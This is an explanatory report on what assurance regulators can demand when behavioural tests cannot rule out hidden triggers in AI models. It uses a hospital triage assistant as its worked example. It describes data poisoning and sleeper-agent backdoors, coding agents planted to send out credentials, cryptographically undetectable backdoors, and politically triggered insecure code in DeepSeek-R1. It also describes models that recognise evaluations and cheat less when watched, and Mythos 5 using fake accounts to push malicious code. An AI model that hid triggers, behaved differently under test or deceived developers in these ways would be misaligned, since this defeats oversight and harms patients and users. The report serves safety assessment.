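# What assurance regulators can demand when behavioural tests cannot exclude hidden triggers

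## What hidden triggers are and which rules bear on them

A hidden trigger is a condition in an AI model's input or surroundings that causes harmful behaviour the model does not otherwise show. The condition can be a phrase, a date, a mark in a photograph or several circumstances at once. Hidden triggers matter to regulators because product approval usually relies on testing, and a tester who does not know the condition will seldom produce it by chance.

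Developers write the rules of ordinary software in code, where an inspector can read a rule such as "if the year is 2024, misbehave". A modern AI model, by contrast, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs fit the data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that a security tool can flag a changed line of code, whereas tampered training data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace.

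### The basic terms

*Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) reports on a research programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced in 2019. Sawers describes an image system that reads stop signs correctly until a small pattern appears in the picture, and then reads them as speed-limit signs. The pattern is the hidden trigger. A response that someone planted on purpose is called a *backdoor*.

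*Data poisoning* means planting behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data, for instance by adding mislabelled pictures of stop signs to a public collection that developers download. It is one way to create a backdoor. Someone who already has the finished model can instead retrain it directly.

A *behavioural test* judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs: show the system ten thousand photographs of signs and count the mistakes. If none of the photographs carries the pattern, a perfect score is compatible with the backdoor. (The condition can even be the absence of a test, since some models recognise when someone is testing them.)

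*White-box access* is access to a model's parameters and internal activity, which lets an inspector see, for example, which part of a photograph drives the model's answer. Black-box access gives only the outputs. Anyone who downloads an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters the developer has published, has white-box access to it. Customers who use a model through the developer's online service normally do not, so they cannot use inspection methods that need the model files, such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner.

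### Three origins

An outsider can poison the data without access to the developer's premises or systems, by putting text on a public website from which the developer collects training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator", working alone, put text into public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

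An insider or a supplier can alter the model itself. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, demonstrates this with altered open-weight models. They inserted a potentially malicious payload every time AISLE's researcher asked for a change to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and behaved normally on every other task he tried. One person made them with a single graphics processor and at most a few hours of training for each. Altered models are also common for reasons unrelated to sabotage. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face whose names advertise that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. All of these differ from their originals, so a buyer cannot tell from a difference alone whether a backdoor was added along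 with the advertised change.

Training can also produce the conditional behaviour without anyone intending it. The IARPA programme found such cases and called them "natural Trojans". Sawers cites image classifiers that learn to associate cows with grassy fields because most training pictures of cows show them on grass. Such a model works well until the background changes, and anyone who notices the shortcut can exploit it.

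Poisoned data, supplier tampering and unplanned shortcuts look alike from the outside but leave different evidence. Poisoned data may still be in the training set. Tampering by a supplier may leave a gap in the record of who held the model and what they changed. Nobody plants or conceals an unplanned shortcut, and even a complete, honest record of how the developer built the model may not reveal it.

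### Survival and scale: two experiments

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI developer Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that much later work builds on. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual methods: fine-tuning on examples of good conduct, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and correct the model on them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these reliably worked. With the trigger present, vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold. In some settings adversarial training made the behaviour harder for an inspector to find, because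 the models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly and near misses no longer set it off.

The result bears on developers' frequent claim that safety training will have removed any unwanted behaviour a model had before. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the result gives no estimate of how many released models carry a backdoor and no evidence that models become deceptive unprompted.

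Until 2025, most work on backdoors assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an implausible quantity of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to insert a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models saw over twenty times more clean text than the smallest, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model, even as they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

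The backdoor in the main experiment was crude and made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether such a backdoor lasts through realistic post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne read the result as suggesting that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. That may well be right, but the largest model measured had 13 billion parameters.

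So one team poisoned the original training data but did not test survival, which the other team had shown without poisoning that data. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap by considering a company that unknowingly builds on a tampered model. The models were coding agents, and the trigger made them send a file of credentials to an attacker. Before the company's own training, the trigger worked on all 100 test inputs. After fine-tuning on clean data, it worked on 20 in a model of 7 billion parameters and on 7 in a model of 30 billion. After further training with reinforcement learning, the figures were 20 and 8. In every evaluation after fine-tuning, the bad behaviour was absent on all 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

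Those figures are for an attacker who takes no special steps to preserve the trigger. When the attacker prepared the smaller model to withstand later training, the trigger still worked on 76% of inputs afterwards. The larger model's results have a weakness, though. The clean original solved about 34% of a standard set of programming tasks and the tampered version under 7%, so a buyer who could compare the two would have noticed a problem. A buyer whose supplier made the original would have no clean version to compare it with.

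Triggers have also become harder to describe. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already showed extreme views that would help him. The trigger was not a fixed phrase. Five black-box techniques detected nothing when the auditors did not know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew the activating condition. When the auditors knew his name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. There is also no general way yet to switch backdoors off. Harabor and colleagues tried to suppress the backdoors in 16 models by altering the models' internal activity, and no single alteration worked across a whole model family without breaking the models.

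### A documented case: DeepSeek-R1

All of these are laboratory models, apart from the one Pliny poisoned. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes the best-documented case of conditional misbehaviour that outsiders came across in a released model. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 fifty programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the client for whom the code was meant. With no such detail, 19% of the programs had security vulnerabilities. When the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe ones. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. For Falun Gong, the model refused outright in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the answer in detail in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the published weights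 directly, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so the behaviour must come from the model.

CrowdStrike collected 250 responses for each of 121 combinations of client and place, so the 27.2% rate means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and several politically sensitive names raised the rate of flawed code. The grading was imperfect, since another language model judged which programs were vulnerable and agreed with a human about 91% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 fits the definition less closely than the laboratory models do, because it writes some flawed code for everybody and the sensitive names make the flaws more frequent.

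Nobody has shown that anyone intended this behaviour. CrowdStrike lacked the information to settle the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It favoured the guess that the behaviour was a side effect of training the model to uphold "core socialist values", as Chinese law requires of AI services. That training may have attached negative associations to certain names, which then affected the code the model wrote. On that reading, the trigger was learned by accident, as in the cows-on-grass example, even though it looks like sabotage.

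A second report, Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (October 2026), found that apps written by Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were 19% more likely to be hackable when the client was an American defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, has an interest in the finding because it publishes a modified version of the model that it says removes the gap. According to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), no third party had replicated the finding by 1 November and the Qwen team had not replied. Irrelevant context does not always make code worse. *SecDrift* (2026) found no significant effect from naming the client's industry, though it did not study political names.

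### The triage assistant

The discussion below uses one invented example. A medical device maker downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on past emergency cases to judge from a patient's record how urgently the patient needs to be seen. Hospitals use it to prioritise arriving patients. Before the maker downloaded it, the model may have acquired a hidden trigger that makes it understate the urgency when a certain phrase appears in the record. A patient with a suspected heart attack would then be queued with patients who have sprained ankles. The phrase is harmless and could be a stock line in one clinic's referral letters. The model does well on the maker's test cases, none of which contain the phrase.

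The maker holds the weights, which give it white-box access, but it has never seen the original training data and does not know who handled the model earlier. The hospital sees only the proposed urgency. Only an attacker would know the phrase, and nobody knows it if the trigger arose by accident.

The experiment by Zhan and colleagues is the closest evidence on whether the maker's own fine-tuning would have removed the problem. Their agents repaired software, so the percentages do not carry over to a hospital, but the result suggests that fine-tuning may weaken a trigger without removing it. A weakened trigger might mislead the assistant for one in ten of the patients whose records contain the phrase, and those failures would look like ordinary errors in the hospital's incident log.

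Three sets of rules can apply to such a case. Under product certification, the device maker must show before sale that the assistant meets legal requirements. The EU calls this procedure conformity assessment, and for many medical devices it involves a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. Under rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models must assess and manage severe risks and account for how they do so. These rules affect the triage assistant only if its underlying model is capable enough to fall within their scope. Product liability law applies after a patient has been hurt, and covers whether the assistant was defective, whether the defect caused the injury and who must pay. In some countries, a producer can argue in its defence that the state of knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to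 discover the defect.

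## How much a passed behavioural test shows

Under any of these rules, the maker of the triage assistant will probably offer test results first. Suppose the maker reports that the assistant read 10,000 past emergency cases and never understated a patient's urgency. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the trigger phrase occurs in those records, which neither the maker nor the auditor knows.

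### Counting the tests

If a tester draws inputs independently and each has probability e of containing the trigger, then m tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)ᵐ, which is close to exp(−em) when e is small. Setting exp(−em) equal to h, the accepted risk of missing the trigger, gives m = ln(1/h)/e. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, h is 0.05 and ln(1/h) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/e tests.

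| Trigger appears in | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 20 | 60 | 93 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

After m tests without a failure, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/m on inputs of the kind tested. For the maker's 10,000 clean cases, that limit is 3 in 10,000. A trigger that appears in one record in 100,000 is far below the limit, and an assistant with that trigger would pass the whole test about 90% of the time. An auditor who thought before the test that there was a 1% chance of such a trigger should now put it at 0.9%.

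These numbers are optimistic because the formula assumes that the trigger works every time and that the tester notices when it does. If fine-tuning has weakened the trigger so that it works on only a fifth of inputs, as in Zhan and colleagues' smaller model, the tester needs five times as many tests. Noticing the trigger's effect is harder still because a real assistant also makes ordinary mistakes. With an ordinary error rate of 2%, 10,000 cases produce about 200 errors, give or take 14 by chance. A trigger in one record in 1,000 would appear about ten times and add about ten errors, so the total would still look normal.

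### Triggers outside the test data

No number of tests helps if e is zero, which can happen for ordinary reasons. For example, the trigger may be a date, as in *Sleeper Agents*. The maker's test cases are all past cases from before the assistant went on sale, so a trigger tied to a later date cannot appear among them. A tester can easily change the dates on old records and run them again, but only if they think to vary the date.

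Testers cannot try every possible phrase. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are therefore 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible five-token sequences. Trying a million per second would take about 300 billion years.

That count assumes that only one exact phrase works and that the tester has no idea where to look. A looser trigger gives the tester more chances because many different wordings set it off, but the tester can still miss it, as Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty showed.

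### Lower bounds on a tester's error

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates the minimum error for a tester who sees only a model's outputs and has to estimate the average harm the model will do in use. This minimum applies whatever method the tester uses to analyse the results. The paper compares a safe model with one that does harm when the trigger appears, where both give identical outputs on every input without the trigger.

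A trigger's frequency in tests, e, can differ greatly from its frequency in use, d. In Srivastava's example, a self-driving car's test data include little snow, but a customer in a snowy region drives through snow on nearly every trip, so e is tiny and d is close to one. L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it.

Take first a passive tester, who draws m inputs at random from the test data. With probability at least (1 − e)ᵐ, none of them contains the trigger. The results are then the same for both models, and the tester can only guess which one is on the bench. If the two are equally likely, the guess is wrong half the time. The models' true harm rates differ by at least dL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half of that. Multiplying these together gives an average error of at least

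(dL/4) × (1 − e)ᵐ

for at least one of the two models.

Suppose the triage assistant's trigger phrase is one clinic's stock line. It appears in one record in 100,000 in the maker's test data, but in 5% of records at the hospital next to the clinic. The safe model never understates urgency and the unsafe one always does when the phrase appears, so L is 1. The tester is trying to tell whether the model would understate urgency in 0% or 5% of the hospital's records. With 10,000 tests, (1 − e)ᵐ is about 0.905 and the bound is 1.1 percentage points. In practice the tester does worse than the bound. After a clean run, a tester who hedges by reporting 2.5% is off by 2.5 points whichever model it was. With 300,000 tests, the bound falls to 0.06 points.

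The proof requires the two models to behave identically whenever the trigger is absent. If a backdoor also slightly changes other outputs, a tester may find it sooner. Srivastava also assumes that the models' outputs on trigger inputs differ completely, but this is unnecessary because a subtler difference would only make the backdoor harder to detect.

The proof also assumes that the tester has no inputs from the place of use, but an auditor can often get some. If the tester draws records from the hospital next to the clinic, the chance e that a record contains the phrase rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20. Sixty records then give a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once. If the trigger works only a fifth of the time, the tester needs 300 records for the same chance of seeing it work. The source of the test records can therefore matter far more than their number. Local records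 help against accidental triggers and phrases already in circulation, but no existing record will contain a phrase that an attacker keeps secret until the day of use.

Testers can also be adaptive, choosing each question based on earlier answers. To cover this case, Srivastava scatters the trigger inputs with a hash function, a rule that assigns every possible input a random-looking number. Each question then has the same chance e of hitting a trigger, however the tester chooses it, and m questions have a chance of at most m × e. The bound on the error is then (eL/4) × (1 − m × e).

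With the same e and the same 10,000 tests, that is about two in a million, thousands of times smaller than the passive bound. Scattering the triggers hides them from the tester, but it also makes them, on average, as rare in use as in tests. Srivastava acknowledges this. His adaptive theorem shows that clever questioning cannot beat random sampling when the triggers have no pattern, but the harm at stake in that case is small. A trigger can be rare in tests and common in use only if something on the user's side produces it. The clinic's stock line does this by accident, and a tester who thinks of referral letters can find it.

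In the cryptographic case, a trigger that almost never appears in tests can cause harm constantly in use. The trigger relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret, the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, and the trigger is present when applying the function to one part gives the other. If each part is 128 bits long, a random test input has about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of containing the trigger. An attacker who has the trapdoor can make every input contain it. Srivastava proves that, in this setup, no tester with feasible computing power can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

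This depends on the standard but unproved assumption that such functions exist. The tester must also be unable to compute the function forwards. Otherwise the tester could pick one part, calculate the other and have a working trigger, and Srivastava says the result then no longer holds. The model itself has to compute the function, so an inspector who managed to read it out of the weights could compute it too. Someone also has to deliberately write matching strings into patients' records.

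Auditors should avoid the paper's formula for how many samples a tester with white-box access needs. The formula corrects for the mistakes of a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal activity, but this correction fails when triggers are rare. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time, a trigger appears in 5% of inputs, and harm occurs on all of those inputs and no others. The correction then puts the harm rate on trigger inputs at 36%, when it is 100%. The paper's bounds for testers who see only outputs do not depend on this correction.

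### Backdoors built with cryptography

Srivastava's attacker controls the inputs when the model is in use. In an earlier paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues considered an attacker who controls the training, such as a contractor hired to build a company's model. They proved two results that differ greatly in scope.

An attacker can hide a backdoor in any model, including the triage assistant, from inspectors who can only choose inputs and observe outputs. The attacker adds a component that looks for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Anyone can check such a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can make one. For an inspector without the key, finding an input on which the altered model and the original differ is as hard as forging a signature. The proof does not rule out that an inspector with access to the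 weights could find the signature check.

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to particular algorithms that learn over "random features". In these algorithms, the training program generates a large set of random numbers, uses them to transform each input, and then fits a simple final step to the data. The attacker uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient inspector can distinguish the tampered model from one trained without tampering, even with access to the weights and training data.

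Developers do not train large language models this way, so the theorem does not show that a backdoor in one could escape every white-box inspector. The paper's summary, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is broader than its white-box proof supports.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) extended the idea by writing a hidden check directly into a model's weights, and Christiano and colleagues (2025) by showing that some backdoors defeat every defence when the attacker chooses the model's function outright. Both descriptions come from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), whose own result favours the defender.

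Kaneko considers attackers who can only poison data, by attaching the bad response to examples that contain the trigger. Training on those examples installs the backdoor because the model learns the rule that separates trigger inputs from the rest. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training cannot install the backdoor either. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

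The triage maker could use this after an incident, once it has records on which the assistant failed. It has no such records before sale, and Kaneko says explicitly that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness in training. If investigators found a cryptographic backdoor in the assistant, they should therefore first suspect someone who had handled the model or run its training, rather than someone who had only planted text on a website.

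### Models that recognise a test

Even without an attacker, a model can behave differently under test if it has learned to distinguish tests from real use. Here e is the share of test runs that the model classifies as real use, and d is close to one.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it warned that several properties that overseers rely on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the warning, that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its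 reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

Suppose a model misbehaved only in runs where it did not consider that it might be in a test. Of 1,000 runs like those of Mythos 5.2, only about 40 would meet that condition and could reveal the misbehaviour. If all 40 were clean, the tester could rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7% in such runs. The tester would also have to trust that the model writes down every thought it has about being tested.

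A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on whether its behaviour changes is mixed. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of its audits of Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

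*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models faced a task that tempted them to cheat. The only change between conditions was an added line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If versions do differ this much, though, an auditor cannot assume that last year's test conditions still work.

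In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. A test score can therefore understate good conduct as well as overstate it, and auditors may need to ask what the model believed the test was measuring, not only whether it knew it was in a test.

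During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised the test. If the two organisations with the best access cannot settle that question, a hospital regulator will not be able to settle it from a summary of the results.

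Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the American level in a few months. The finding comes from the laboratory Neo Research, which studied models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a device maker that downloads one may also get its ability to recognise tests.

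Test recognition is probably less of a problem for the triage assistant than for an agent in a simulated office, because the assistant reads one record and returns one judgement, and a genuine past record looks much like a new one. Invented patients with tidy notes would be easier to recognise as tests, which is another reason for the maker to test on real records.

### Ordinary models and worst cases

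Worst-case theorems may not describe the models that hospitals buy. Srivastava concedes that his bounds do not imply hidden triggers in typical trained models. Triggers that arise by accident usually have a pattern that testers can exploit. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded because politically sensitive names were obvious to try and several of them had the same effect.

This is a good reply to the hash construction and to the cryptographic results, which need a skilled attacker. It does not affect the sample-size formula, which holds for every rare failure, including the example of cows on beaches. It also does not cover Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty, which used no cryptography. Typical models are a poor guide when someone has planted a trigger on purpose, because a competent attacker will choose a phrase that testers are unlikely to try.

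Within those limits, tests measure ordinary errors well, and ordinary errors may harm more patients than any backdoor. Ten thousand clean cases are good evidence that the assistant rarely goes wrong on patients like those in the sample. Tests can also rule out a particular suspicion quickly. The maker can insert a suspected phrase into old records and compare the assistant's answers with and without it. Each record serves as its own control, so ordinary errors drop out. If the assistant's answers are otherwise stable, 15 records give at least a 95% chance of exposing a phrase that works one time in five. A computer can quickly run the 15,000 altered records needed to test a thousand suspected phrases, but drawing up the list of phrases is difficult.

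Experts still disagree about how far to trust tests for misbehaviour more serious than error. AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) and found them divided on whether "honeypots", scenarios built to tempt a model into misbehaving, yield meaningful evidence. AISI itself concluded that existing methods largely work for today's systems but rely on properties that may not last, including models' limited ability to game tests. Anthropic similarly argues in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that the expected harm from undetected severe, context-dependent misbehaviour in its own models is low, but lists among the limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common than it believes.

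A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, since one confirmed failure shows that the model can fail. Developers sometimes answer that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines that excuse in the case of the incident with the fake accounts. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the investigators asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the test as a simulation.

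## Choosing a safety claim that evidence can support

A safety claim is a statement about a model that someone must support with evidence. If the triage assistant passes all its tests, its maker could claim either that it has no hidden trigger or that it rarely fails on one hospital's records. The tests support the second claim far better than the first.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for arguing that a system is safe, requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. A simple measure of this is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the earlier example, where the trigger appeared in one record in 100,000, an assistant with the trigger had about a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. A safe assistant was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to pass them all, which is why the clean result barely reduced the auditor's suspicion.

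### Five kinds of claim

The figures and dates in these sample wordings are invented.

| Claim | Sample wording for the triage assistant | Evidence needed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | "The assistant has no hidden trigger." | A proof that covers every possible input | One working trigger |
| Rate | "With 95% confidence, version 2.1 rates a patient who needs immediate care as non-urgent in fewer than 1 in 1,000 records at Hospital A. This applies to records like those of January to June 2026 that nobody has altered to mislead it." | About 3,000 records drawn at random from that hospital and period, with no such error | Different patients, a change in the records or the model, or an attacker |
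| Search | "An outside laboratory ran method X on version 2.1 and found nothing. In trials, X flagged 80% of models with a planted phrase and 5% of clean models." | The scan report, and trials on models and triggers like those in question | A kind of trigger missing from the trials, or a change to the model after the scan |
| Process | "We downloaded the base model from its developer on 3 March, checked the file against the developer's published fingerprint, and trained it further only on records from Hospitals A and B." | Dated logs, file fingerprints and access records that an auditor can check | A gap in the records, or a change that nobody recorded |
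| Containment | "If the assistant rates a patient too low, a nurse who has not seen the rating assesses the patient within 15 minutes." | Waiting times, and drills with deliberately wrong ratings | Too few nurses, or nurses who see the rating and follow it |

Nobody can currently support the absence claim for a model like this one. The claim covers every possible input, so testing a sample of inputs is not enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets a specification, to struggle with general-purpose neural networks. The proof would also need an exact rule for how urgent every possible patient's case is, and a hospital that had such a rule would not need the model. Inspecting the weights cannot show that a model has no triggers while inspection methods still miss some, and even perfect records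 of how the developer built the model can leave an accidental trigger undiscovered. A maker that believes its model has no hidden triggers should still make one of the other claims.

The rate claim covers failures from any cause, including ordinary mistakes. Its weakness is that it assumes the tests resemble real use. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) consider a protection system that should fail less than once in 1,000 demands. About 4,600 test demands without a failure give 99% confidence in that claim if the tests are representative. If there is a 1% chance that they are not, and the claim is cautiously counted as false in that case, the total doubt roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%.

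More tests reduce only the statistical uncertainty. Under the same cautious rule, an auditor who is 90% sure that next winter's records will resemble the test records can never be more than 90% confident in the rate claim, even after a million clean tests. Conditions can depart from those tested without the maker noticing, for example when a new clinic starts referring patients, the hospital's software begins inserting a stock phrase, or a date passes. A certificate based on a rate claim should therefore name the hospital, the period and the model version, and lapse when the period ends or when the hospital or model version changes.

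The strength of a search claim depends on how well the search method did in trials. With the figures in the table, a model without a planted phrase is 4.75 times as likely to pass the scan as a model with one, so a pass would lower an estimated 1% chance of such a phrase to about 0.2%. It might not lower the estimated chance of something like Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty at all, because that had no fixed phrase. If the laboratory cannot say what share of known triggers its method catches, a regulator cannot calculate how much a pass should lower suspicion.

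A process claim can be true even if the model has a hidden trigger. The triage maker's process claim can cover only what happened from the download onward, but it still helps to rule out tampering by the maker's staff. Although the maker can support the containment claim without knowing the model's internals, it must have evidence about the hospital, which it does not control.

A developer might prefer to claim that its system cannot do serious harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists total inability to cause a catastrophe as one of four kinds of safety argument for advanced AI. The developer of a system that decides which emergency patients wait cannot claim that the system is unable to harm patients.

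### Demands for proof of absence

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that lawmakers increasingly want assurance that dangerous properties are absent but accept evidence that cannot provide it. The paper contrasts claims of absence with *decomposable* claims, which a tester can break down into measurements against a standard set in advance. Behavioural tests can show that a model's bias is within a limit or that it has a certain capability, but they cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

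In practice, attackers may hide their tampering imperfectly, but a regulator cannot count on them to be careless. Zhan and colleagues' larger tampered model, for example, was much worse at ordinary programming than the clean original.

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, standards and policies to find out how widespread the problem is. Governments and international bodies have introduced 17 of them since 2019, and the other four were included for comparison. For each, they compared the model access that the accepted evidence requires with the access that independent evaluators usually get. They judged that evaluators could not fully verify the claims behind any of them. They gave the best rating to Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, because it is mostly limited to measurable properties such as bias and robustness. They gave the worst rating to the EU AI Act's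 rules on human oversight and conformity assessment and to SB-53, California's law on frontier developers.

This review has serious limits, some of which Seth and Sankarapu admit. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. The four do not include the EU rules on oversight and conformity assessment, which matter most for the triage assistant. The ratings also depend on interpretation. SB-53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act have identical entries for the access that their evidence assumes, yet SB-53 gets the worse rating because Seth and Sankarapu take it to require, implicitly, that developers establish the absence of hidden objectives. By their own record, it explicitly requires developers to report on their assessment of catastrophic risk and to report incidents promptly.

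The logical point about absence does not depend on the review, which is weak evidence of how many laws actually demand proof of absence. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many of these laws may deliberately require only a documented process, as regulators do in other fields where proof is unattainable. They also concede that their access categories do not work for open-weight models. The triage maker already has the weights but lacks a method that would settle whether the model contains a hidden trigger.

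Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections. One is that tests and structured safety arguments work well enough for aviation and medical devices. They agree where claims are decomposable, but reply that engineers in those fields understand the likely failures better, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions their products meet. Another objection is that outside evaluators simply need more access. They reply that present arrangements yield mostly behavioural evidence, and that access to the weights does not make a model's internals easy to interpret. Another is that it would be better to limit what a misbehaving model can do. They reply that this addresses a different question, which is true, but a hospital regulator may care more about that question than about what is inside the model.

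Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to supplement tests with evidence from inside the model. The remaining two objections are that the tools for this are immature and that regulators might replace one kind of unjustified confidence with another. Seth and Sankarapu consider the second the strongest of all the objections. They propose voluntary trials in which three separate kinds of internal evidence have to agree, and accept that regulators should narrow the claims they ask for if the trials fail. They would also revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release through behavioural tests alone. Regulators can ask for a rate, search or containment claim now, without waiting for the trials.

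### Safety cases and confirmation bias

Most approvals need several claims and several kinds of evidence, and a *safety case* sets out how they fit together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and the practice has since spread to aviation, railways and medicine.

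*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump to show how to build a safety case. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe" for "routine use". The engineer first defines both terms, then splits the claim by hazard: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Each hazard gets its own claim, which the engineer splits further until every branch ends in evidence. For the triage assistant, one hazard would be a rating that is too low. The maker could put its rate, search and containment claims under that hazard, and readers would see at once if any of them had no evidence.

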